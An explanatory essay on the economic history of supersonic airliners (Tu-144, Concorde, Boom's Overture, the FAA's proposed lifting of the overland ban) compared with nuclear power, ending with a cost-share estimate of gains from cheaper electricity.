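The Soviet Union had no campaigners opposing supersonic flight and no ban on overland booms. It had long distances to cover, and its state airline, Aeroflot, didn't have to make a profit. Its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde.

The Tu-144 was a much rougher aircraft than Concorde. It needed its afterburners, which spray extra fuel into the exhaust, throughout its supersonic cruise, while Concorde needed them only for short periods. The cooling system was so loud that passengers passed each other notes. One Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973. Aeroflot flew passengers once a week between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, from November 1977 to June 1978, carrying a little over 3,000 people on 55 flights. The service stopped soon after an improved version crashed on a test flight. The Soviet government ended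 the programme in 1983.

Reason calls Concorde the only supersonic passenger jet that reached the market, but the Soviet Tu-144 also carried passengers on weekly flights for seven months. It flew over land, with government backing and without protesters, and still didn't last, so it is useful evidence about why supersonic airliners failed. However, Concorde was a better aircraft, so the Tu-144's record can't show how Concorde would have done with the same freedom.

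### The American ban under revision

President Trump signed an executive order on 6 June 2025 directing the FAA to repeal the overland ban. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), which predicted opposition from environmental and noise groups. The proposal would let airlines fly supersonically over the United States if the boom at ground level stayed at or below 0.11 psf, about an eighteenth of Concorde's.

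Congress is working on the same change. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reported that the House passed a bill in March 2026. The bill was still before Congress in August, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA aims to finish its rules by mid-2027.

The FAA expects the first operators to use a technique called Mach cutoff, which relies on sound travelling faster in warm air. Sound travels at about 660 miles per hour at cruising altitude, where the air is about −57°C, and about 760 near the ground, at 15°C. This difference bends a descending shock wave upwards. If the aircraft flies faster than sound at its altitude but slower than sound at ground level, the wave turns back before reaching the ground, and people below hear at most a faint rumble.

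The ratio of those two speeds is 1.15, so in still air the technique works only up to about Mach 1.15. That limits how much time it can save. The table gives cruising times for the 2,450 miles between New York and Los Angeles, ignoring wind, take-off and landing.

| Cruising speed | Time |
|---|---|
| Mach 0.85, a typical airliner | 4.4 hours |
| Mach 1.1, within the Mach cutoff limit | 3.4 hours |
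| Mach 1.7, for comparison | 2.2 hours |

Passengers would save about an hour, but the aircraft would be flying at a speed where drag is particularly high. The crew would also need accurate weather data along the route, because wind and temperature change the limit.

Scientists disagree about whether the FAA should limit booms by pressure. William Crossley of Purdue University told Aerospace America (2026) that a simple pressure level can't show how annoying a flight will be, and suggested a measure closer to human hearing. Victor Sparrow of Pennsylvania State University thought the limit would probably protect the public until better data are available, especially since it also covers booms that bounce off the upper atmosphere and reach the ground far from the aircraft. Crossley is right that people don't hear pressure directly, but that may not matter much with a limit this low. The FAA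 chose 0.11 psf because it still lacks data on what level of boom people will tolerate, and the same lack of data led to the ban in 1973.

The proposal doesn't cover take-off and landing noise, which contributed to the cancellation of the 2707. The FAA doesn't expect any manufacturer to apply for certification of a supersonic airliner until it issues standards for this noise.

### What has flown and what is planned

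NASA's X-59, which Lockheed Martin built, may provide the missing data. Its long nose keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a thump like a car door closing 20 feet away. It first flew on 28 October 2025 and passed the speed of sound on 5 June 2026 (NASA, 2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions for its later tests (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026).

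By late October the X-59 had made about 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). NASA had not yet shown that it was quiet. A chase plane flew alongside on each of the first 25 flights, and the chase plane's booms drowned out any sound from the X-59, according to dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight*. NASA plans to measure the sound next, then fly over selected towns and ask residents about it. Even if residents don't mind the thump, the FAA's proposal would forbid it over land wherever it exceeds 0.11 psf.

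Boom Supersonic, a Colorado start-up, is closest to building a new supersonic airliner. Its small test aircraft, the XB-1, which used second-hand military engines, broke the sound barrier in January 2025 and demonstrated Mach cutoff on 10 February. The company's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. According to Reason, founder Blake Scholl spoke in 2021 of 100-dollar tickets. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) puts the target near today's business-class fares, which is more plausible given how much fuel a supersonic aircraft burns.

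| Machine | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| XB-1 test aircraft | flew in 2024 and 2025 |
| X-59 | flying, with noise tests to come |
| Core of Boom's engine | first ran on 21 November 2026 |
| Boom's complete engine | test planned for mid-2027 |
| Boom's gas turbine for data centres | first deliveries planned for mid-2027 |
| Overture | planned, with an official date of 2029 |

Boom counts 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American Airlines and Japan Airlines. According to TecnoAndroid's *Boom Supersonic, United dubita del debutto di Overture nel 2029* (2026), these are conditional agreements, with deposits of undisclosed size, that let the airlines buy the aircraft when it is available. Airlines once held similar options on 74 Concordes, but few became sales.

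In March 2026 United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, put the chance of Overture entering service at 50%. In October he said it would not enter service in 2029. Scholl then conceded that it might be a year or two late. Boom's factory in North Carolina, which the state helped to pay for, has stood largely idle since 2024.

The engine has been the hardest part to secure. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and the other large engine makers declined to join, so Boom is building its own. To help pay for it, the company is adapting its core into a 42-megawatt gas turbine for AI data centres. It plans to make 25 of these turbines a year by 2028 and 50 a year by 2029 (Boom Supersonic, 2026).

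Its launch customer, the data-centre developer Crusoe, ordered 29 turbines for 1.25 billion dollars, but the deal collapsed in September 2026. Scholl says other, unnamed customers will receive about 250 megawatts of turbines in 2027, which is about six machines.

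## Concorde: a working aircraft that almost no airline bought

Congress ended Boeing's supersonic airliner project by refusing to fund further work. Britain and France could not abandon Concorde as easily because they had committed by treaty to develop it together. They finished the aircraft, and it carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the two countries' state airlines bought it.

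### A treaty without an exit

In March 1959 a committee of British manufacturers and government engineers recommended an airliner that could carry about 150 people across the Atlantic at 1,200 miles per hour or more. Much of what is known about the decisions that followed comes from Owen's *Concorde* (2002), the record of a 1998 seminar of ministers, officials, engineers and pilots who had worked on the project. Nick Gardner, who prepared the project's cost estimates, recalled at the seminar that the committee had no economists and had expected development to cost £75 million to £95 million and the market to be 150 to 500 aircraft.

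Britain first asked the United States to share the work, but the Americans wanted a faster aircraft. France was planning its own supersonic airliner but lacked a suitable engine. British ministers were divided. Henry Brooke of the Treasury worried that neither the manufacturers nor the national airline, BOAC, would put in their own money. The deputy prime minister, R. A. Butler, reported to the Cabinet without a recommendation and told his colleagues he thought they would go ahead and regret it. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan settled the question by saying he would not let the French president, Charles de Gaulle, build it alone.

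Britain and France signed the treaty on 29 November 1962, agreeing to share the work, costs and sales income equally. The July draft had covered only feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November the draft covered designing an aircraft, and the signed version also covered producing it. Because it was a formal international treaty with no withdrawal clause, a government that left could face a claim for damages at the International Court in The Hague.

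British officials at the seminar recalled two reasons why the treaty had no exit clause. Christopher Benjamin, a private secretary at the Ministry of Aviation, had asked the minister, Peter Thorneycroft, who answered that you could not start something so large with the French on the assumption that you were going to stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard from colleagues that the omission was deliberate because the French usually backed out. If she was right, British negotiators made the treaty hard to leave to keep the French from withdrawing. The British government then spent about ten years looking for a way out itself.

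Britain first tried to withdraw in October 1964. Ten days after taking office, Harold Wilson's Labour government announced, without first consulting the French, that it wished to "re-examine urgently" the project. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, had learned of the plan only the day before the Cabinet approved it. The government's lawyers advised that if Britain withdrew, it would lose in The Hague and might have to pay around £200 million. In January 1965 ministers confirmed that they would honour the treaty. Jenkins later heard strong hints, which he could not verify, that the French would have given up if Britain had refused once more. He thought that a confidential approach could have ended the project quietly.

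### What development cost

A minister gave Parliament a series of estimates of Concorde's development cost. Hansard, Parliament's official record, prints them both in the prices of the day and in constant 1962 prices. The last column of the table converts the 1962 prices to 2023 prices, using an inflation factor of about 17.7 implied by a table in Kelsey (2023), *When Missions Fail*, a study of Concorde and Britain's nuclear reactors.

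| Date of estimate | Prices of the day | 1962 prices | 2023 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 1962 | £150–170 million | £150–170 million | £2.7–3.0 billion |
| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million | £4.4 billion |
| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million | £8.5 billion |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million | £9.3 billion |
| December 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million | £10.2 billion |

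The final development cost was £1,126 million in the prices of the day, of which Britain spent £574 million and France £552 million (Hansard, 1981). This was about seven times the first estimate in cash terms, or about three and a half times after adjusting for inflation.

Other published totals differ because they count different things. *Concorde's first British test flight* (2019), on the British government's history blog, gives an original estimate of £70 million and a cost of over £1.3 billion. Those figures probably cover Britain alone, because they are close to the British figures in Hansard. The British share of the 1962 estimate was £75 million to £85 million (Hansard, 1985), and gross British government spending up to 1987 was £1,358 million (Hansard, 2003). The £1,358 million includes production and support as well as development.

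Gardner explained to the seminar why the cost kept rising. As Concorde gained weight, it needed a bigger wheel. The wheel was a tight fit in the wing, so the engineers added a bulge to the wing. The bulge increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a heavier structure to hold it and an even bigger wheel. The designers had to redo the whole aircraft at least twice, each time with costlier materials and methods, and production costs were about four times what they had expected.

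Decisions outside the design office added to the cost. Concorde's engine had been developed for a British bomber, the TSR-2, and when ministers cancelled the bomber in 1965, the Concorde programme had to pay the whole cost of the engine. Britain and France also worked on a separate medium-range version for the French before dropping it. Flight testing took about 5,500 hours, compared with fewer than 1,500 for the Boeing 747.

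San José State University attributes about a third of the increase in the cost estimate up to 1973 to inflation, a third to additional development work and a fifth to errors in the first estimates. The government's constant-price figures suggest that inflation accounts for slightly more than half, since the estimate rose by about £905 million in total but by only about £415 million in 1962 prices.

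The real part of the increase was predictable. In 1967 Peter Champion of the British Aircraft Corporation, one of the two main builders, used the record of earlier projects to forecast Concorde's final weight and completion date. He predicted a weight of 400,000 pounds, and the aircraft weighed 405,000. He predicted certification in 1974, which was two years too early. Colleagues called his paper "dangerous nonsense", and the managing director told him to tear it up but came to accept it in the following months.

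### Seventy-four options and nine orders

By May 1967, 16 airlines held 74 options on Concorde. According to Owen, even the word "option" overstated their commitment, because they had only reserved places in the delivery queue. Sir George Edwards, who ran the British Aircraft Corporation, called the options "phoney orders". Airlines took them mainly so that no competitor would get supersonic aircraft first, and they took 122 options on Boeing's rival design for the same reason.

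According to Sakade's study of the British Cabinet papers, *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, Pan Am announced on 31 January 1973 that it would not use its options on Concorde. TWA released a similar statement minutes later. Pan Am had options on seven aircraft and TWA on six, and Time reported that their withdrawals left options on 38. The other airlines soon dropped those too, because they had mostly wanted Concorde in order to keep up with Pan Am.

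Pan Am had lost $150 million since 1968 and did not want to ask its bankers for more money. The builders quoted $46 million, including spares, for a Concorde with 108 to 128 seats, compared with $25 million for a 747 with 375 seats, so each Concorde seat cost roughly six times as much. Pan Am also calculated that Concorde would burn two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. That ratio is well below the six and a half in the previous section, probably because the earlier comparison used payload weight, which included the 747's freight.

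Pan Am turned Concorde down in January 1973, nine months before the Arab-Israeli war that led to the oil shock. It expected fuel to become more expensive, but oil was still cheap at the time. Some accounts nevertheless blame the shock for the airlines' withdrawal. *Love that Bird*, in the London Review of Books, calls the cost of fuel "the last straw", and Haug's (2021) *Concorde Flies Passengers at Supersonic Speeds* lists the energy crisis among the airlines' reasons. The shock weakened an already poor case for buying Concorde and helped to ensure that the airlines did not return.

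### What an hour had to be worth

Pan Am thought it might have to charge as much as 20% more than its first-class fare, which was $888 for a return trip between New York and Paris in the high season of early 1973. The Concorde fare would then have been about $1,066. The flight took four hours instead of seven, so a return trip saved six hours. A passenger should choose Concorde if an hour is worth more to them than

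*(Concorde fare − ordinary fare) ÷ hours saved* = (1,065.60 − 888) ÷ 6 = $29.60.

Transport planners usually value an hour of business travel at about the traveller's hourly cost to the employer, and an hour of leisure travel at roughly half the traveller's hourly earnings. An ordinary American worker earned about $4 an hour in 1973, and the break-even value was about seven times that. Someone working 2,000 hours a year needed a salary of about $59,000 for an hour of business travel to be worth that much, and about twice that salary for an hour of leisure travel.

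The result depends heavily on which fares the passenger compares. The table adds two cases. In the first, Concorde costs 50% more than first class. In the second, the passenger would otherwise fly economy, which is assumed to cost half as much as first class.

| Choice | Extra fare | Break-even value per hour | Matching salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde at 20% over first class, or first class | $178 | $30 | $59,000 |
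| Concorde at 50% over first class, or first class | $444 | $74 | $148,000 |
| Concorde at 20% over first class, or economy | $622 | $104 | $207,000 |

A 20% premium was reasonable for a senior executive who already flew first class, especially if the employer paid, but not for nearly everyone else. The calculation also overstates Concorde's benefit because it ignores the timetable. A passenger who had to wait three hours longer for the day's only supersonic departure saved no time overall.

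Airlines also hesitated because the people most likely to buy Concorde tickets were their own first-class passengers, so much of the income from Concorde would replace first-class fares on their 747s. Pan Am's planners feared that only "a few flush playboys and expense-account executives" would think the time saved was worth the money.

### The attempt to leave in 1974

British governments repeatedly reviewed Concorde from 1965 onward. Sir Philip Jones, who later ran the project for the government, recalled that the Cabinet examined it every three to six months. In 1968 the technology minister, Tony Benn, got the French to agree that the project would be judged partly on its commercial prospects. The British hoped that a market collapse would then count as a "fundamental change" that released both sides from the treaty, but the French interpreted the agreement differently.

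Edward Heath's Conservative government seriously considered cancelling Concorde in 1970 but put off the decision, partly because it was negotiating to join the European Economic Community and did not want to offend France. It then set up a small policy unit to advise the whole Cabinet. The unit's head, Lord Rothschild, opened his 1971 paper on the aircraft with the words "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started." He still advised ministers to continue on political grounds.

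By early 1974, after the airlines had withdrawn, a joint committee of British and French officials agreed that the market had virtually disappeared. Labour returned to power in March, and the chancellor, Denis Healey, told the Cabinet that the economic case for cancellation was overwhelming. An official study found that cancellation would leave the aircraft industry largely unaffected. British Airways, which had taken over from BOAC, expected Concorde to lose £110 million over ten years of operation.

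Wilson met Jacques Chirac, the French prime minister, on 26 June 1974 and asked how he would respond if Britain proposed abandoning Concorde. Chirac rejected the idea. France wanted three more aircraft beyond the 16 already finished or under construction. On 19 July Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to complete the 16 and build no more, and by the end of the year the two governments had exchanged notes setting out the new terms. The agreement kept Britain in the project but limited its losses. In the mid-1960s officials had assumed that 150 Concordes would be built, and the factories in Bristol and Toulouse could build three a month.

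### Did ministers commit the Concorde fallacy?

The *Concorde fallacy*, also called the sunk-cost fallacy, is the mistake of continuing a project because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose a company has spent £80 million on a machine, needs another £20 million to finish it, and expects to earn £10 million from it. Finishing the machine would lose the company another £10 million, while stopping would lose nothing more. The £80 million is gone either way and should not affect the decision, but people often finish the machine so that the money will not have been "wasted".

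The British records don't fit the sunk cost fallacy well. In September 1970 the Cabinet secretary, Burke Trend, told ministers that they should expect to lose whatever they spent next, even if they wrote off everything spent so far. Ministers therefore had the estimate of future losses that people committing this fallacy leave out.

Britain continued mainly because leaving looked expensive. In 1964 the estimated development cost was £275 million, so Britain's half was at most about £138 million. Lawyers put the damages for leaving at £200 million, so it was cheaper to finish Concorde than to abandon it, even if nobody bought one. Denza, who did the legal research, explained that damages would have had to cover the French losses, so Britain would have paid half the bill while France took all the credit.

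In 1970 the costs of continuing and cancelling were closer. Officials at the Ministry of Technology estimated that cancellation would save about £150 million, while the attorney general thought damages could be anywhere from £40 million to £230 million. If the two figures are comparable, cancellation could have left Britain anywhere from £110 million better off to £80 million worse off. By 1974 the case for leaving was stronger. Sakade concludes that continuing cost Britain more than the penalty would have, but Johnman and Lynch, historians of the treaty whom he cites, concluded the opposite. Sakade is probably right about the 1970s, when most of Britain's production losses were still to come, but probably wrong if his claim extends to 1964.

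Ministers also refused to add to their losses on Concorde when they had the choice. They declined to support a "stretched" version in 1971. In late 1973 the manufacturers asked for another £150 million for an improved version, of which they said they would sell at least 130, but officials rejected the forecast.

The sunk-cost fallacy may still have had some influence. Cancellation would have forced a government to explain publicly where the money had gone, which would have been awkward whatever the legal position. Kelsey shows that in July 1970 officials at two departments advised their ministers to cancel, and that both ministers left most of this advice out of their Cabinet papers. One of them, Geoffrey Rippon, had been a junior aviation minister when the project began, but he argued for Concorde on the basis of future export earnings and good relations with France, not past spending. Benn,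 Concorde's strongest defender in the Cabinet in 1974, represented a Bristol constituency where jobs depended on the aircraft.

The worst mistake was committing to the whole project in a single stage, before Britain had spent much, with no points at which the governments could review it and withdraw. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised them for this in 1973. A treaty with a cheap exit after the first design study would have let Britain leave in 1964, and the lawyers' estimate of damages would not have mattered.

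### Fourteen aircraft in service

Scheduled flights began on 21 January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. Concorde had been designed for a different route, but the United States had not yet agreed to let it land. In February the American transportation secretary, William Coleman, approved a trial of up to 16 months, and flights to Washington began on 24 May.

New York was harder, because the Port Authority, which ran Kennedy Airport, had banned Concorde in March. The Port Authority accepted the airlines' claim that the aircraft could meet the airport's noise limit of 112 decibels, but wanted more time to study its low-frequency noise. In May 1977 a federal judge, Milton Pollack, ruled that Coleman's decision overrode the ban. An appeal court reversed him, holding that an airport could refuse landing rights under a reasonable noise rule that treated all aircraft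 alike. Pollack then ruled that the Port Authority's long delay in deciding was unreasonable and discriminatory. The appeal court upheld this ruling, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, and flights to New York began on 22 November 1977.

The builders made 20 Concordes, according to BAE Systems' *BAC Concorde*: two prototypes, two pre-production aircraft and 16 production models. Fourteen entered service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France. British Airways had ordered five and Air France four, and in 1979 the governments gave them the other five. Haug says the airlines operated all 16 production models, but two were used only for testing. Gardner told the seminar that some other airlines would not have accepted a Concorde as a gift.

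Most of the other routes failed. Braniff, an American airline, extended the Washington flights to Dallas at subsonic speed from January 1979 and stopped in June 1980. Air France dropped Washington in 1982 and British Airways in 1994, leaving New York as the only regular year-round destination. Owen puts the total at over two million passengers in nearly a quarter of a century, or about 83,000 a year for both airlines together. A 375-seat 747 making one crossing a day, 61% full, would carry as many.

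### Three sets of accounts

Claims that Concorde was a financial disaster and claims that it made money are often both right, because they refer to different accounts.

| Account | Spent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments, development | £1,126 million | nothing, written off |
| British manufacturers, production to 1979 | £368 million | £147 million |
| French manufacturers, production to 1979 | 3,386 million francs | 1,552 million francs |
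| British Airways, first five aircraft | about £160 million | written off in 1979 |

The British and French governments never recovered any of the development cost. Britain spent £574 million on development, a net £221 million on production, and £82 million on supporting the aircraft in service between 1980 and 1984. The total of about £877 million is close to Owen's figure of £880 million. Hansard gave a higher total of £1,062 million in 2003, partly because it covers a longer period, from 1956 to 1987. All these totals add pounds from different years, so they understate the cost in today's money.

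The manufacturers earned back only about 40% of their production costs in Britain and 46% in France. They had been expected to finance production themselves, but the British government admitted in 1966 that they would not. British production cost £368 million and brought in £147 million. The difference of £221 million is exactly what the government recorded as its net cost of production, so taxpayers covered the whole British production loss.

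The airlines also did badly at first. British Airways bought its aircraft with public capital, on which it was supposed to pay the state a dividend. By March 1978 it had failed to pay about £20 million of this, according to Hansard. In 1979 the government let it write off the purchase cost in return for 80% of any future surplus from Concorde, but no surplus appeared. In 1984 the airline paid £16.5 million for the stock of spare parts and took over the continuing support costs from the government, which released it from the 80% rule.

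The airline's operating profit followed from these two agreements. The first removed the largest cost from its books. The second let it keep all of each extra pound that Concorde earned after costs, instead of only 20p, which gave it more reason to increase those earnings. With premium fares on the New York route, the flights brought in more than they cost to run.

This profit left out the cost of the aircraft. At the £32 million each that British Airways had paid for the first five, seven would have cost £224 million, and repaying that over 20 years at 5% interest would take about £18 million a year. That price was also far below the cost of building and developing each aircraft. At about 11.8 francs to the pound, the rate implied by the development figures, production cost some £41 million per aircraft and development another £70 million. Repaying the full £111 million on each of seven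 aircraft would take over £60 million a year.

W. D. Lowe, a Concorde captain and manager at British Airways, told the seminar that the returns probably justified a price of about £35 million an aircraft. He would not give the figures, which he called commercially sensitive, so nobody could check this. If he was right, Concorde's earnings in its best years could have covered its purchase price but not the rest of what it cost to make.

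British Airways was nevertheless right to ignore these costs when it decided whether to keep flying Concorde. The aircraft already existed, no other airline wanted them, and grounding them would not have recovered the money. An operating profit was a good reason to continue the flights, but it was not evidence that building the aircraft had been worthwhile.

### Henderson's "Two British Errors"

In 1977 David Henderson, who had been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s, tried to measure the loss to the whole country. His article, "Two British Errors", examined Concorde together with the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR), a British nuclear design that the state's engineers had promoted as cheaper than American reactors. The first AGR station, Dungeness B, was due in 1970 but was completed only in 1983, at more than twice the planned cost after adjusting for inflation, and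 Britain never exported an AGR. Henderson called the two projects "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind".

He used cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a country gave up for a project with what it got in return. For the reactors, he asked what Britain would have paid if it had built American light-water reactors, at an estimated £132 per kilowatt in 1973 prices. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* gives his upper estimate of the loss as £2.1 billion. Kelsey gives the total for both projects as £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices, which was 12 to 13 times what all British universities spent on research and development. If that total uses the upper estimate for the reactors, Concorde's share is about £2.3 billion, or about £17 billion in 2023 prices.

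The government's net cash spending on Concorde up to the end of 1976 was only £727 million, according to Hansard (1977). Most of the difference probably arises because economists restate old spending in current prices and add the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At 10% a year, the rate the Treasury then used to judge public investment, £100 spent in 1966 counts as £236 by 1975.

Soft Machines, a blog on science policy, argues that Henderson underestimated the cost of building light-water reactors instead of AGRs. Britain's own light-water reactor, Sizewell B, cost £2 billion in 1987 prices, whereas his estimate implied about £800 million. The blog also points out that the AGRs went on producing low-carbon electricity for decades. The cost comparison is weaker than it looks, because Sizewell B was a single reactor and France built dozens of similar ones at a fairly steady cost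 in the same period. But the AGRs' long service does mean that the loss on them was probably smaller than Henderson thought. Neither objection affects his verdict on Concorde, which had no comparable late benefit.

Henderson blamed state engineers who dominated the advice to ministers. He also blamed a Whitehall custom that each department gave the Cabinet a single view, so doubters within the department went unheard. Kelsey finds support for both explanations in the archives but rejects Henderson's claim that the government learned nothing. The government had cut Concorde to 16 aircraft, and by 1977 its own policy unit was recommending American reactors.

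### The end of the service

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed after take-off from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. The authorities suspended Concorde's certificates of airworthiness the following month, and the twelve aircraft still in service stayed grounded while engineers made safety changes. Before the accident British Airways had estimated that its airframes could fly until 2006 and possibly 2012. Flights then resumed after the changes, but demand had fallen, and both airlines had stopped flying Concorde by the end of October 2003.

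## What kept nuclear power and supersonic flight small

Nuclear power and supersonic flight both fell short of their forecasts, but by very different margins. Concorde made its last commercial flight in 2003, while the world's reactors generated more electricity in 2025 than ever before. Reactor programmes also differed greatly between countries, so the table treats American and French reactors separately. The figures for reactor utilisation come from AI Impacts.

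| | American reactors | French reactors | Supersonic airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical success | Yes, running at about 90% of capacity | Yes, running at about 70% because they follow demand | Concorde flew for 27 years, the Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months |
| Unit cost over time | Rose about ninefold in a decade | Rose about 65% over six series | Concorde's development cost rose about 3.5 times in real terms, and production stopped at 20 aircraft |
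| Strength of the rival | Coal cost about the same in 1967 and less later | Weak after 1973, when oil became expensive | Very strong: a 747 seat cost about a sixth as much to buy |
| Harm to third parties | Accident risk and waste, but far fewer deaths than coal | The same | Sonic boom along the whole route, and airport noise |
| Public opposition | Stopped single plants, never won a national ban | Large protests, little effect on policy | Helped to end American funding and delayed flights to New York |
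| Role of the state | Promoter and regulator, with mostly private buyers | Owner, planner and lender | Paid for development, and in Europe for most of the production loss |
| Final share | About 18% of electricity | About 68% of electricity | About 83,000 Concorde passengers a year |

### What the cases have in common

Both technologies had to win customers from rivals that already supplied nearly the same thing. Reactors competed with coal plants to supply electricity, and Concorde competed with the 747 for transatlantic passengers.

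A technology that sells a standard product can still grow, however. Solar farms also sell ordinary kilowatt-hours, and solar power caught up with nuclear because panels became cheaper as factories made more of them. In 2020 the investment bank Lazard, whose figures AI Impacts tabulates, put the levelised cost of a new American solar farm at 29 to 42 dollars per megawatt-hour, compared with 44 to 73 for gas, 65 to 159 for coal and 129 to 198 for nuclear. Levelised cost makes solar look better than it is because it leaves out the cost of supplying power after dark, but the gap with nuclear is too wide for that to explain all of it.

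Falling costs probably could not have saved Concorde, though they might have saved reactors. If Concorde's production cost had fallen by 20% with each doubling of output, the classic rate for aircraft, the 150th aircraft would have cost about half as much as the 20th. Even if the builders had passed on the whole saving, Pan Am would have paid about three times as much for each Concorde seat as for a 747 seat, and Concorde's fuel consumption would not have fallen.

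Harm to third parties is harder to weigh as a cause, because coal did far more harm than either technology and kept its market for decades. The American government valued the damage from carbon dioxide at 51 dollars a tonne, which puts the climate damage from coal power at about 41 dollars per megawatt-hour. Adding that to Devanney's estimate of 50 dollars for coal gives 91 dollars, well inside his range of 70 to 120 for nuclear. Coal was cheaper partly because the people who burned it did not pay for the damage.

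Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha found a similar result when they studied Germany's reactor closures. Closing half the fleet avoided about $0.2 billion a year in costs from nuclear waste and accident risk, but added $1.8 billion a year in climate damage.

People may fear reactors more than coal because reactor accidents are rare and dramatic, while coal smoke kills people continually. AI Impacts finds this explanation incomplete because nuclear accidents are much more notorious than the worst dam failure, which killed about 200,000 people, or the worst gas explosion, which killed about 500. The link with nuclear weapons and a disproportionate fear of radioactivity may account for the rest of the difference.

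Fear of nuclear power also affected its cost, though how it did so is disputed. Activists may have sought stricter American rules to hold reactors back, or the regulator may have had no reason to care whether anyone built them. AI Impacts could not tell which. Opposition to the sonic boom is easier to explain, because everyone under the flight path could hear it.

Opposition and harm explain much of where and when these technologies stalled. They explain much less about why supersonic flight failed in the Soviet Union, where nobody could object to it, or why American utilities cancelled reactors before 1979. High costs account for the Soviet failure, and a slump in demand for power accounts for most of the American cancellations.

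### Why reactors spread further than Concorde

The simplest difference between nuclear power and supersonic flight is the size of the cost gap. The estimated costs of nuclear and coal stations in 1966 and 1967 were close enough that a change in fuel prices or interest rates could tip the choice either way, whereas no plausible change in prices would have made Concorde as cheap as a 747.

The 1973 oil shock made reactors more attractive, because fuel is a small part of their cost, and France ordered them in large numbers. But it made Concorde, which burned several times as much fuel per passenger as its subsonic rival, less attractive.

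It also mattered who decided to buy. EDF could choose reactors on behalf of nearly every household in France, and the households received the same electricity as before. Britain and France could give Concordes to their national airlines, but each passenger still decided whether to pay the higher fare.

Reactors are also cheap to run once they are paid for. Lazard estimated that running an existing American nuclear plant costs about 29 dollars per megawatt-hour, less than a quarter of its lowest figure for a new one. This helps explain why nuclear power still supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity after decades in which relatively few reactors were built. Concorde, by contrast, remained expensive to fly even when the airlines had paid almost nothing for the aircraft.

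### The cost-share rule

The histories show why these technologies sold poorly, but not how much a country would have gained if they had sold better. Economists have a simple way to approximate that gain, based on a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. Daron Acemoglu has since applied it to AI.

American electricity illustrates the derivation. In about 2021, electricity sales were about $400 billion and total U.S. output was about $23.3 trillion.

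1. Power companies find a way to supply the same electricity with 4% less labour, fuel and equipment.
2. This frees labour, fuel and equipment worth 4% of 400 billion dollars, or 16 billion.
3. In a competitive economy, the price of these resources equals the value of what they would produce elsewhere. Other industries can therefore use them to make about 16 billion dollars' worth of additional goods.
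4. Dividing by total output gives the proportional gain, 16 ÷ 23,300, or about 0.07%.

In general, if *s* is spending on the input as a share of total output and *c* is the proportion by which its cost falls,

*gain in total output ≈ s × c*.

Here that is 1.7% × 4%, or about 0.07%. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending becomes 10% less productive and total output falls by 2%.

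When cheaper electricity lowers other prices in the economy, those reductions are part of the original gain of 16 billion dollars. A bakery with a lower power bill can sell cheaper bread, and a café can then sell cheaper sandwiches, but adding their savings to the total would count the same money twice.

The extra electricity people use when it is cheaper does not help much either, because the last kilowatt-hour they buy is worth about what it costs. The economist James Hamilton makes this argument about petrol in Econbrowser's *Energy theory of value* (2005). If a litre were worth much more to people than its price, they would cut back on clothes or films instead of petrol.

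### Cheaper electricity, and free electricity

The 16 billion dollars in the example is AI Impacts' estimate of how much the United States would save each year if more favorable regulation let reactors replace coal for a fifth of its electricity. That is about 48 dollars per American. Coal's share of American electricity had fallen from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, so the estimate covers replacing all the coal power that was left. If regulation had allowed the switch in 1980, reactors would have replaced much more coal and saved more money.

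Baqaee and Farhi's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2017) puts the electricity industry's sales at roughly 4% of American output, and EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* puts them at roughly 3%. These figures may include sales between power companies as well as sales to customers. Even at the higher share, a 4% cut in the industry's costs adds only 0.16% to output.

Free electricity would save the whole 400-billion-dollar bill, or 1.7% of output. That is a large sum, but it is less than the American economy usually adds in a year, and output would rise only once. Free reactors could not have saved that much, because much of the bill pays for wires and staff. If generation makes up 60% of the bill, free generation is worth about 1% of output.

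These figures assume that people would use no more electricity than before, which is unrealistic when the price falls a long way. The last column of the table uses a much more generous assumption, that people keep spending the same share of their income on electricity however cheap it gets. A 90% fall in price would then lead them to use about ten times as much.

| Fall in the cost of electricity | Gain in output if people use no more | Gain if they spend the same share of income |
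|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 1.7% | no finite answer |

The two columns hardly differ for small changes, so economists can ignore the question when they study a 4% saving. For a 90% fall, the answer depends mostly on whether people would find good uses for ten times as much power.

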